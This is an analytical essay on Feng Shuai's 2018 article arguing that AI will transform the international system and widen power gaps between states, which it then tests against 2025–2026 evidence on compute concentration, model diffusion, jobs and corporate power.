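# Feng Shuai's "International Relations in the Age of AI: Toward a Transformed and Unequal World"

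## The article, its author and the texts that show what it says

"International Relations in the Age of AI: Toward a Transformed and Unequal World" (人工智能时代的国际关系：走向变革且不平等的世界) is an article by Feng Shuai (封帅), a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese foreign-policy think tank. It appeared in early 2018 in *Foreign Affairs Review* (外交评论), the journal of China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing, on pages 128 to 156 of the year's first issue. Feng examines how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the international system, meaning the states and other actors of world politics, the distribution of power among them and the rules they follow. Feng's thesis, summarized in the title, is that AI will change that system and widen the power gap, which is the difference in military, economic and strategic capability between the states that lead in AI and those that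 lag.

Feng seems to have held a junior post at the time. *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*, an undated English article whose contents place it close to 2018, lists Feng as an "Assistant Fellow" of the Shanghai institutes. It is on the website of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a Beijing organisation for unofficial diplomacy. Feng continued to write about AI while moving into more senior posts. *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (鲁, 田 and colleagues, 2023), a report on international rules for AI, lists Feng among seven contributors, as assistant to the director of the Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies, a part of the Shanghai institutes. *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration* (Feng, 2026), a contribution to that year's Shanghai Forum, lists Feng as the same institute's deputy director.

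When the 2018 article came out, AI had recently become a business. Feng dates its rapid growth from about 2010, when deep learning, a way of training computer programs on large numbers of examples, began to take hold. Yau (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Politics*, a comment in the journal *Review of Global Politics*, dates the commercial era from the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later China's State Council issued a national plan for "new-generation" AI, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In early 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT, a typical AI system did one kind of task, such as recognising faces or translating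 text.

Feng treats the national plan as part of a historic opportunity for China, which Feng says is entering an industrial revolution at the forefront of science and technology for the first time. Investors were willing to pay for research. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the largest Chinese internet companies, could afford to recruit scientists abroad, and more than 750 million internet users supplied data in 2017. So Feng writes about inequality between states from inside China and expects China to be among the winners. The English article ends more cautiously, warning that change on this scale carries unpredictable risks and that social scientists share the duty of preparing for them.

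### What the other texts establish

In July 2018, a few months after the 2018 article appeared, Feng and Zhou Yiqi cited it in an article on AI and how states make strategy. Zhou later also contributed to the 2023 report on international rules. Feng and Zhou quote a passage from page 129 in which Feng writes that earlier technologies were tools, but AI becomes a "creative partner". They also cite pages 141 and 142 for the claim that AI will make the world more unequal.

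This strategy article is the best evidence for the two passages because Feng wrote both it and the 2018 article. The quotation establishes the wording on page 129 and shows that the contrast between tool and partner is part of the opening of the argument. The citation is weaker evidence because it shows only that Feng made the claim about inequality near the middle of the 2018 article, not the reasoning behind it.

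The English article contains much more of that reasoning. Feng repeats the "creative partner" idea there almost word for word, then discusses military affairs, employment, the power of large companies and the future of the international system. Feng also cites Xi Jinping's report to the 19th Congress of the Chinese Communist Party, which met in October 2017, and gives the number of internet users in China for the same year, so Feng cannot have finished the English article before late 2017 and probably finished it soon after. The close match with page 129 suggests that the Chinese and English articles share some drafting. However, nothing in the English article identifies it as a translation, and it could equally be a summary or a separate piece for foreign readers. It is also much shorter, at a few thousand words, while the Chinese article fills 29 journal pages.

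The text of the 2018 article remains unseen except for the passages on pages 129, 141 and 142, so it is unclear what evidence Feng offered in it, which scholars Feng answered and what exceptions Feng allowed. A claim that occurs only in the English article shows what Feng thought at about that time, but not that *Foreign Affairs Review* printed it.

### AI as a "creative partner"

Feng argues that past technological revolutions changed the tools and methods people use to transform the world, whereas AI can work out people's needs from large amounts of data and so becomes "a creative partner that is directly involved" in transforming it. Feng concludes that the relation between people and technology will change deeply, and that the actors, structure and rules of the international system will change with it. Feng also says that existing theories of international relations "face severe tests".

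AlphaGo had shown the public what such a partner might be like. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. While a better missile helps a country carry out its existing plans more effectively, a program like AlphaGo for diplomacy or war would give it plans that its own strategists might never have thought of. Feng's argument about strategy depends on this possibility.

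The contrast between tool and partner is too sharp. People gave AlphaGo the rules of Go and the aim of winning. A technology can also change world politics while remaining a tool, as railways and the steamship did. Feng's point holds up better as a claim of degree, that AI shifts a larger share of planning from people to machines. That weaker claim is enough to support the argument about inequality, since a country without such machines would have to plan unaided.

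### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Feng divides the development of AI into three stages. The first is narrow AI (弱人工智能, literally "weak AI"), which works only in particular domains. Feng describes it as a variety of solutions for separate fields, not a single technology. A narrow system can improve with practice, but developers have to build a product for each domain. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had used one learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by December 2017, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game.

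General AI, the second stage, would be about as intelligent as a human being and could solve problems across domains. Feng adds that it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and that it would replace people in most routine jobs. A program might hold a convincing conversation but be unable to run a warehouse or keep a company's accounts, and the definition leaves unclear whether a system that meets only some of the criteria would count as general AI.

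The third stage is superintelligence, which Feng regards as hypothetical. In the English article, he defines it as an intelligence far beyond the best human brains in scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This closely follows a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in the 1990s. Feng leaves this stage to philosophers and does not forecast world politics under it.

Feng's reasons for expecting the first stage to last depend on how deep learning works. A deep-learning program is a network of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. During training, the network produces an answer for each of many examples, and an algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a network that learns from photographs, units in the early layers come to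 respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in the later layers to whole objects such as faces. Feng describes this as a move from simple features to more abstract ones, and observes that deep learning works best where the task has a clear goal and data is plentiful.

Nobody chooses the final weights by hand. An engineer can inspect all of them and still not be able to explain why the network gave a particular answer, which is why researchers call such a network a "black box". Feng writes that the designer has "no idea whatsoever" which patterns the model has found. That was an exaggeration even in 2018, when researchers could already identify some of the features that individual units responded to, but most of what happened inside a large network was obscure.

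Feng infers from the black box that general AI is "almost unlikely to emerge in the existing theoretical framework". This does not follow, because a network could work across many domains even if people cannot read the patterns inside it. Feng may have meant that engineers who do not understand what a network has learned in one field cannot carry it over to another, but Feng does not spell this out in the English article. Feng's definition of the first stage already contains a better reason to expect AI to stay narrow, which is that a new system must be trained for each task.

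Feng also relies on a forecast by the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, which had projected that general AI was several decades away. Feng concludes from this that human society will remain in the age of narrow AI for a long time. This is slightly inconsistent with Feng's definition of general AI, which refers to systems "that will emerge in the foreseeable future". The two statements agree only if the foreseeable future is several decades long and somebody finds a new theoretical framework in the meantime.

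Western writers made much the same assumption in 2018. Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, a June report from the London institute Chatham House, also expected AI to remain limited to specific tasks for the foreseeable future. In May the political scientist Michael Horowitz published an article on AI and the balance of power, which the University of Pennsylvania's political science department describes as concerned with "advanced, narrow applications in particular". Feng's choice was therefore ordinary for 2018, though by 2026 Feng was speaking of "the era of AI agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

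Feng analyses only narrow AI, which makes the thesis less speculative than the title might suggest. The conclusion about inequality requires only a large number of specialised systems, most of them held by a few countries, rather than a machine with human-level intelligence. The restriction also limits the forecasts. For instance, Feng expects sovereign states to remain the most important actors in the international system, but makes that prediction only for the age of narrow AI.

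### Three levels of change

Feng sorts the effects of narrow AI into three levels. Their order is partly causal, because some effects reach world politics directly while others first pass through each country's economy and government. The first level is particular fields, where countries apply AI to strategic decisions and their armed forces, which alters the balance of power among existing actors. The second is institutions inside states, where the spread of AI from one industry to the next strengthens capital against labour and gives more influence to those who own or understand the technology. The third is the international system, where these domestic changes spread across borders and gradually alter how states and other actors govern the world economy, what rules they follow and who counts as an actor.

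## How AI is supposed to widen the gaps between states

Feng gives three reasons to expect AI to widen the power gap between states. It improves strategy and makes war cheaper, it shifts wealth from labour to the owners of technology, and it gives companies and scientists a share of political power. All three reasons come from the English article. Another argument, about what happens once rival states also have AI, comes from the strategy article Feng wrote with Zhou Yiqi. Feng may have argued for the inequality claim differently in the 2018 article.

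### Better decisions

Feng describes relations between states as an "incomplete information game", in which each government has to estimate its rivals' capability, intentions, interests and determination because it cannot observe them directly. Governments have traditionally relied on statesmen's judgement for these estimates, which Feng regards as little more than speculation from limited intelligence.

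AI would let governments estimate risks as probabilities instead of guessing. A government considering a blockade could, for example, compare a 10% risk of war under one plan with a 30% risk under another. Deep learning would also find options that people would miss, because the system works out its own tactics for reaching a goal instead of imitating human decisions. It would learn from its mistakes and learn more about an opponent's habits with each encounter. It would also not get tired or angry. Feng concludes that a state without such help would be at an "absolute disadvantage" in assessing risks, choosing a strategy and carrying it out.

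The best evidence for this in 2018 came from games. Go is a poor model of diplomacy because both players see the whole board. Poker is closer because players hide their cards, and in January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of it. But poker has fixed rules and a score in money, and Libratus could practise on an enormous number of hands. Weather forecasters can also check thousands of forecasts against the weather, but there haven't been thousands of blockades to test forecasts of war, so an estimated 10% chance of war could be precise and badly wrong. AI might still help with narrower tasks, such as spotting troop movements in satellite images. That would give a state an advantage, though hardly an absolute one over a rival with strong allies or nuclear weapons.

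### Cheaper wars

Feng calls war "a relatively simple and closed field" compared with society as a whole, and therefore expects AI to do well at it. Weapons would learn basic control in a virtual environment, and an AI system would then coordinate them in battle. The system would react faster than any human staff and could run several operations at once. Armies have sometimes made up for inferior equipment with cleverer tactics. Feng expects this to become harder, because the better-equipped side would also have better tactical advice.

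The expense of war and the political damage that casualties do at home deter governments from fighting, and AI would reduce both. An air force has to train each pilot separately, but it can copy a trained program to every drone of the same type, and it still has the program when some drones are lost. Unmanned weapons also keep soldiers away from the fighting. Feng infers that large countries would restrain themselves less and that their arms race would speed up.

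The political part of this argument has some support from before the AI boom. In 2011 the Obama administration told the US Congress that it could continue the air campaign in Libya without authorisation, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. But Libya could not strike American cities. Feng's claim that unmanned weapons bring casualties "close to zero" can only be true of the side that has them, and only while the other side cannot reach its territory.

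The threshold for war should therefore fall most when strong states attack weak ones. Huang Zhong (2019), in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* (AI and international relations in the next ten years), likewise expects AI to make Western states more willing to attack small and medium-sized countries. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (on AI and the form of war) that nuclear deterrence would still keep the peace between great powers.

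### Work and wealth

The economic argument starts with unemployment inside each country. Feng calls replacing human labour with machines the "core logic" of the AI industry. In an ordinary recession, companies lay off workers and hire again when demand recovers. Unemployment caused by AI would be structural, meaning that the lost jobs would not come back with a recovery. Feng expects it to last throughout the age of narrow AI and to grow as AI enters more industries.

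Feng expects the gains from AI to go mainly to the owners of capital. Wages would lag behind productivity, and people with low incomes or little education would lose most. Feng also predicts a "huge gap" between AI-related and traditional industries within five to ten years. Between countries, the few that monopolise AI at first would make very large profits, which would attract still more capital and talent. Developing countries would have only a limited time to modernise.

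Feng does not say why the window would close. One plausible reason is that poor countries have often industrialised by offering cheap labour. South Korea exported clothing and wigs in the 1960s, before it built ships and made computer chips. If a factory in Germany can make shirts with almost no workers, low wages give Bangladesh much less of an advantage.

The weakest step is the claim that new jobs will not replace the lost ones. Earlier machines also destroyed jobs, and new kinds of work eventually appeared. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives reasons why AI could be different: it automates cognitive tasks, it has many uses, companies can spread it across the world, and it matters to national security. Its global reach is most directly relevant to inequality between states, because one company can sell the same program in many countries at once and take business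 from local firms in each. Carvalho also thinks AI could create great abundance and freedom, so these features do not settle the outcome.

Job losses could also narrow the power gap, since the countries that use AI most should lose jobs first, and mass unemployment could weaken them. For the gap to widen, the leading states must gain more from AI than they lose through unrest at home. They might manage this by taxing the profits of AI companies and supporting people who lose their jobs. A poor country that loses its export industries to foreign machines has no such profits to tax, so the argument is stronger for the poorest countries than for those in the middle.

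### Companies and scientists

Feng argues that AI's political effects follow from its economic ones, because the way a society produces wealth fundamentally determines who has power in it. AI requires large investments over many years, so big multinational companies own most of the important data and advanced technology. They can use algorithms to decide what the public sees. In time, governments would have to share some of their control over finance and information with these companies.

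Feng expects scientists to gain influence because only a few researchers can do the core work of developing AI, and they are hard to replace. Governments, companies and scientists would form a pyramid of power in each country. Governments would keep control of security, taxation and the lawful use of force. Companies would provide some public services, including data and economic information, while scientists would supply basic standards and moral influence.

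The same arrangement would then spread to world politics. Feng predicts that companies and the scientific community will gain legal status as international actors. Companies would provide public goods to smaller countries and bargain with them over other matters. They would compete peacefully, since they have no legal right to use force. Scientists would help build a global consensus.

Feng presents this mainly as a change in who takes part in world politics, and says less about why it should make states more unequal. Dependence connects the two, because a small country that relies on a foreign company for its payment system cannot easily reject the company's terms. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report on developing countries and AI governance, Cai and Guan (2026) find that the concentration of capital and AI models increases dependence on a few countries and large firms.

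But a company that became independent would take power from its home government too. The leading states gain from their companies' strength only if they can still direct or at least tax those companies.

It is harder to accept Feng's view that states and companies will fully agree on breaking the scientists' monopoly of knowledge. Many leading AI researchers work for companies, and a company profits when its researchers know something that its competitors do not, so it would rather keep that monopoly.

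### When rivals have AI too

Much of the English article concerns a world in which some states have AI and others do not. Feng and Zhou add a second stage in the strategy article. At first, the few states that apply AI to strategy can hold a first-mover advantage, which gradually erodes as AI spreads. The contest then becomes what they call "data-algorithm competition", in which all the main rivals use AI and the result depends on who has the better data and algorithms.

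In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, states A and B both claim an island that B holds. A values the island at 100 units and attacks only if its expected gain (100 times the chance of success) exceeds its expected cost.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost in money | Cost of casualties | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI | 50% | 50 | 30 | 40 | No |
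| Only A has AI | 80% | 80 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Both have AI, and only machines fight | 50% | 50 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Both have AI, and B can strike A's cities | 50% | 50 | 20 | 50 | No |

When state B also acquires AI, state A loses its advantage, and its chance of success falls back to 50%. Attacking is still worthwhile as long as only machines fight, because both sides now lose less in a war. The spread of AI can therefore close the gap between two rivals and leave the threshold for war as low as before. The threshold rises again only if B can seriously harm A's population.

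Feng and Zhou expect competition in this second stage to push states to give up human review of what their AI systems recommend. Suppose state A's officers take six hours to check each plan, while state B's system acts at once. A's plans will often be out of date by the time the officers approve them, so A has a reason to shorten the check or drop it. The officers may also be unable to understand the plans, since Feng expects AI to propose "complex strategies that human thinking patterns cannot understand". Officers who approve all such plans aren't really reviewing them, but rejecting them all would give up much of the benefit of AI.

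The pressure is real in missile defence, where minutes matter. It is much weaker in a trade negotiation or the choice of an ally. These can take months, so a government could keep human review and lose little. States also do not all have to race. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* (Beyond dualism), sorts relations between countries over AI into four types: regulation and control, joint development, confrontational racing and cautious separation. Which type develops depends on how high the risks are and how easily the parties can identify them. In April 2025, after the paper appeared, China Daily quoted Feng as saying that competition between major powers over AI was "inevitable", but that they should look for opportunities to cooperate within it.

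### Are the decisions neutral and rational?

Feng calls AI "an objective and neutral decision-making system" that only its parameters can affect. That overstates its neutrality, because the parameters come from examples and goals that people choose. Suppose a navy trains a system on its own officers' reports, and the officers tend to describe a rival's ships as aggressive. The system will learn to predict aggression from those ships and will repeat the same error every time, even though fatigue doesn't affect it.

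Feng and Zhou acknowledge that strategic goals are often vague. In Go the goal is to win, but a government in a territorial dispute may want to keep the territory, avoid a war, protect its trade and satisfy public opinion, and somebody has to decide how much each is worth. In the hypothetical example, a leader of A who counted casualties as a loss of 15 instead of 40 would attack even if neither side had AI, and the calculation would be equally rational with either number.

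This caveat is a problem for Feng's assumption in the English article that strategy and military affairs have "relatively clear targets and rich data". The claim about rich data is also doubtful. Armies have plenty of data from radar and exercises, but very little about full-scale war between major powers, which last fought one another on a large scale in Korea in the early 1950s. They can simulate as many wars as they like, but a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect.

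Feng and Zhou also warn about black boxes. If a system estimates that an attack has an 80% chance of success, A's leaders may be unable to find out whether the estimate rests on B's fuel supplies or on an accident in the training data. With costs of 30, the attack is worthwhile only if the true chance is above 30%, which the leaders cannot check. If B also uses AI, they would have to predict the behaviour of a system that B's own engineers cannot fully explain. AI could then make a crisis more uncertain, although Feng expects it to "minimize uncertainties in a strategic game".

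In *人工智能与国际关系学* (AI and the discipline of international relations), Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025) question the ideal of pure rationality. Scholars have long simplified states into rational actors without human feelings. They argue that AI comes close to making this actor real and so exposes what is wrong with it, because a machine can imitate intelligence and kindness but experiences neither. Tang and Pang want the discipline to pay more attention to people's welfare, emotions and morality. On this view, a leader's reluctance to send people to their deaths is part of good judgement, and an AI without it would not necessarily be a better adviser.

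Feng's argument about inequality assumes only that governments with AI will make better decisions on average than governments without it, not that their decisions will be purely rational. Even this assumption could be wrong for a time if the first governments to use AI trust it too much, which would make being first a disadvantage.

### Diffusion and a lasting gap

Feng and Zhou say that diffusion will erode the first lead, but also warn that the gap between states may become impossible to close. Both can be true if followers keep receiving new technology late. If the leader's AI capability doubles every year and a follower obtains each advance two years later, the leader is always four times as capable. Their capabilities might be 4 and 1 in one year, 8 and 2 the next, and 16 and 4 the year after. The follower eventually gets every advance, but the difference between them grows from 3 to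 6 to 12.

Not knowing the methods is unlikely to hold a follower state back for long. DeepMind published the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned without human games, in October 2017. By May 2018, Facebook had released its own program based on that work, along with the code. But Facebook had trained it on about 2,000 graphics chips, which few governments or universities could have afforded at the time.

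Capital is therefore the most convincing of the barriers. Feng stresses the need for huge, long-term investment, and Cai and Guan find that the concentration of infrastructure makes it harder for other countries to build AI capacity.

Talent is a weaker barrier, because universities can train more researchers and researchers can move. Feng describes the scientist community's power as a feature of the transition to the AI age. But the gap could persist if most of the best graduates leave for the countries that pay them most.

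A lead in data can grow, because a company with many users collects more data, improves its product and attracts more users. Military data is even harder for a follower to obtain, since no country will sell its submarine records. A country also needs computing power to train a system on its data. But in fields that engineers can simulate well, computing power can replace data, as it did when AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself.

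Scarce capital, talent and data can explain why a gap lasts even as AI spreads, but they do not make it permanent. Feng writes only that some countries will have a monopoly "for some time". The gap would be permanent only if the leaders kept improving and each improvement kept bringing more power, and the second condition may not hold. A country with a few hundred nuclear weapons can deter one with several thousand, and a moderately good AI system might likewise be enough to detect an attack or defend a coast. Large countries with money and engineers could then catch up in the ways that matter most to their security, while many small ones would still depend on others.

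### Advice for China

China is the clearest example of a country that hoped to catch up. The last section of the English article, "China's Strategic Choice", discusses how it could do so. Feng considers state industrial planning a more important advantage than investors or the size of the internet market. He cites a three-year AI action plan and the 2017 national plan, and recommends that China use its strengths, repair its weak points and "take an important position in the new international system".

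Feng offers no comparable advice to weaker states. He predicts "an era of growing inequalities" but does not discuss aid, shared technology or international rules that might reduce them. Most of his advice would be useless to a small country, which cannot create an internet market of China's size. Feng says that China's plans will benefit the development of AI worldwide, but does not explain how the benefits would reach countries without an AI industry.

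The 2023 report on international rules, to which both Feng and Zhou contributed, proposes a remedy. 鲁 and colleagues recommend that China give priority to helping countries of the Global South (broadly, developing countries) develop and use AI. They suggest cooperation in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and want China to share its experience with AI in health care, education, agriculture and city management. They also want China to represent developing countries in negotiations over rules. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for international cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai, amid fears that AI would entrench the gap between rich and poor nations (Asia Times, 2026).

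This would help weaker states use AI sooner, but it might not make them less dependent, because a country that runs its hospitals on Chinese systems still needs a foreign supplier. The country would gain more if the help included training its own engineers and building computing centres that it controls.

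## What had happened by late 2026

By late 2026, researchers could estimate which countries had the AI chips needed to run their own computing centres. Feng had no such estimates in 2018. The English article dates only one of its main forecasts, the "huge gap" between industries, which Feng expected between about 2023 and 2028. For the others, evidence from 2025 and 2026 can show only whether the world was moving in the direction Feng expected.

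### Who has the computing power

Feng was right to expect concentration in compute, the total calculating capacity of AI chips, but China is a distant second to the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries combined account for roughly 18%. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, the US share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

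China has about 18% of the chips, but many are weaker models, partly because US export controls keep the best ones out. Epoch AI can work from customs records because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, but smuggled chips are harder to count. It estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. If the 10% estimate of China's share of compute missed all of them, the true share would be around 15%. Federal Reserve (2026) staff also treat their data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. Even so, China would need several times its estimated compute to match the United States.

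In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a January 2026 article in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl writes that US firms control roughly 70% of global compute and Chinese firms around 10%. These figures resemble Epoch AI's but group compute by owner instead of location. A data centre that Microsoft builds in Brazil adds to Brazil's compute by location, but an American company decides who may use it. Ownership is the more important measure for a country worried about dependence, but it is incomplete because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to their owner, not to the customer who uses them.

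Most countries are even further behind in making models. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the leading models in Epoch AI's database. The database does not cover every model, so it could be missing useful systems from small countries.

In *The AI Divide*, also in *Foreign Affairs*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. According to Observatorio Global's summary, *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, they argue that other states can align with one of the two, play them against each other or pay for technology of their own. Aligning gives a country access to AI but takes away some of its independence.

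The gap in use is much smaller than the gap in compute. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft AI Economy Institute, 2026) estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The difference had grown by almost a percentage point in six months. But the estimate counts a student who asks for one recipe the same as a company that automates its accounts, so it doesn't measure how much either gains.

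In a second article, *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht is more hopeful about middle powers. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting the best AI to their governments and economies. Canada, for example, could get more out of an American model than a less organised country with more chips. But the American supplier or government could withdraw Canada's access to the model.

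### How quickly others catch up

The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes the numbers the network learned in training, so anyone can download the model. A government can run it on its own machines, where nobody abroad can switch it off. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

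In the earlier example, a two-year lag left the follower with a quarter of the leader's capability. With capability still doubling every year, a lag of 93 days would leave it with about 84%. But a constant lag becomes more serious as progress speeds up. If capability doubled every three months, the follower would have only about half.

The lag has not been shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months for models released from January to May 2026. In cybersecurity, which matters more to armed forces than most other tested skills, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap in overall capability to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These comparisons cover only released models, so a laboratory with a stronger unreleased model would be further ahead than they suggest.

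Followers also benefit from falling prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, so a ministry with a million such questions would have paid about $400 instead of $300,000.

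Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A hospital also has to pay people to connect the system to its records and check the answers, and these costs may not fall at the same rate. Some of the decline may also be temporary. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the article that investors cover AI companies' losses, which lets the companies charge less than they spend to provide the service.

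Meanwhile, staying at the frontier of AI has become more expensive. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A poor country has no prospect of paying for next year's AI capability, though it can buy last year's for very little.

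China is slightly behind in the quality of its models but very far behind in the means to run them. The first four comparisons below come from Epoch AI. The last comes from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), which reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Capacity of one large data centre | SpaceX's Colossus 2: 100 | Huawei's Horinger site: 7 |
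| Compute produced by a leading chipmaker in 2026 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: less than 4 |
| AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic: 100 | Six leading firms: about 10 |
| Best model's test score, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro also cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, so a single answer from the Chinese model may be almost as good and cheaper. But a country with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many copies of a similar model to test weapon designs, search satellite images or serve customers. Kahl similarly calls compute, rather than models, the most significant American advantage.

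The monopoly that Feng expected "for some time" has therefore lasted only months for any given level of ability, as Feng and Zhou's account of diffusion would suggest. The forecast of inequality has held up well for the capacity to make advanced models and run them on a large scale.

### Jobs and wealth

Much less evidence supports Feng's forecast of lasting unemployment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations was stable or grew.

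Software companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The economists tried to remove these influences by comparing workers inside the same firm, and the decline remained. This makes AI a plausible cause but doesn't prove it, because a firm short of money may stop hiring beginners in some jobs but not others.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots, and users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the economists found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The American and Danish results can both be true, because a loss among beginners in a few occupations could disappear in an average over workers of all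 ages.

Neither study can show that the job losses are permanent. That would take at least one full cycle of recession and recovery. The Danish records also end in 2024 and the American ones in mid-2025, before the much more capable agents of 2026.

Projections point to larger effects, but they measure exposure to AI. Gmyrek and colleagues (2025), in an index for the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, estimated that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. The share was 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. Exposure means that AI could do some of a job's tasks, such as writing up a nurse's dictated notes. It doesn't mean that the worker will lose the job.

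The difference between 34% and 11% supports the objection that rich countries will feel the disruption first. Generative AI works mainly with text, images and code, so it threatens exports from call centres in the Philippines sooner than those from shirt factories in Bangladesh. Feng's fear that developing countries have limited time to modernise may come true first in services, which some of them had hoped would replace manufacturing as a way to grow.

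Feng's forecast about capital looks more accurate than the one about unemployment. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This fits the "huge gap" between industries that Feng predicted, and it happened within the period Feng gave. It does not show that AI has made poor countries poorer, because they may gain from cheap services even while chip owners gain far more.

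### Companies as political powers

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press (2026) called the biggest such offering ever, and investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The share price fell below the offering price within a week, then recovered strongly. Market value reflects expected profit and is a poor measure of political power, because Anthropic cannot tax anyone and its value can fall by hundreds of billions of dollars in days.

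Research spending is better evidence of a shift in power from governments to companies. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. It also quotes OpenAI researchers, who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI "now exceeds the military research and development budgets of nearly every country". The first comparison exaggerates the difference because it excludes Pentagon spending and counts private investment of all kinds, not just research. Still, American officials must usually ask a company what the next model can do.

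Governments have kept the powers that Feng reserved for them. The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, however much Nvidia would earn there. Anthropic's listing puts it more firmly under American securities law. AI companies also depend on each other. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

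Feng predicted more specifically that companies would gain legal status as international actors. A stock listing does not give Anthropic that status, and the company cannot join the United Nations or sign a treaty. Feng was right that companies' influence would grow, but so far they have gained it through contracts, lobbying and control of scarce technology.

### Scientists or employees

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* seems at first to show Feng's scientist community entering politics. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. The signatories worked for competing firms and addressed a danger that crosses borders, which comes close to the global consensus that Feng expected scientists to build.

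But they asked a government to act and claimed no authority of their own. They also signed as employees, who need their companies' compute to do their work. A physicist with a good idea could once test it in a university laboratory, while a researcher who leaves a leading AI company usually loses access to tens of thousands of chips.

Their employers' reaction makes it hard to judge how independent the employees were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The employees' letter may have influenced these executives, or the employees may have asked for something their employers could already accept. A company that is ahead can also benefit from a slowdown.

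Conflicts between staff and management are a better test. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Their influence didn't last, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board gave way. They had this power because the company could not replace them, but they used it to bring back their own manager, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

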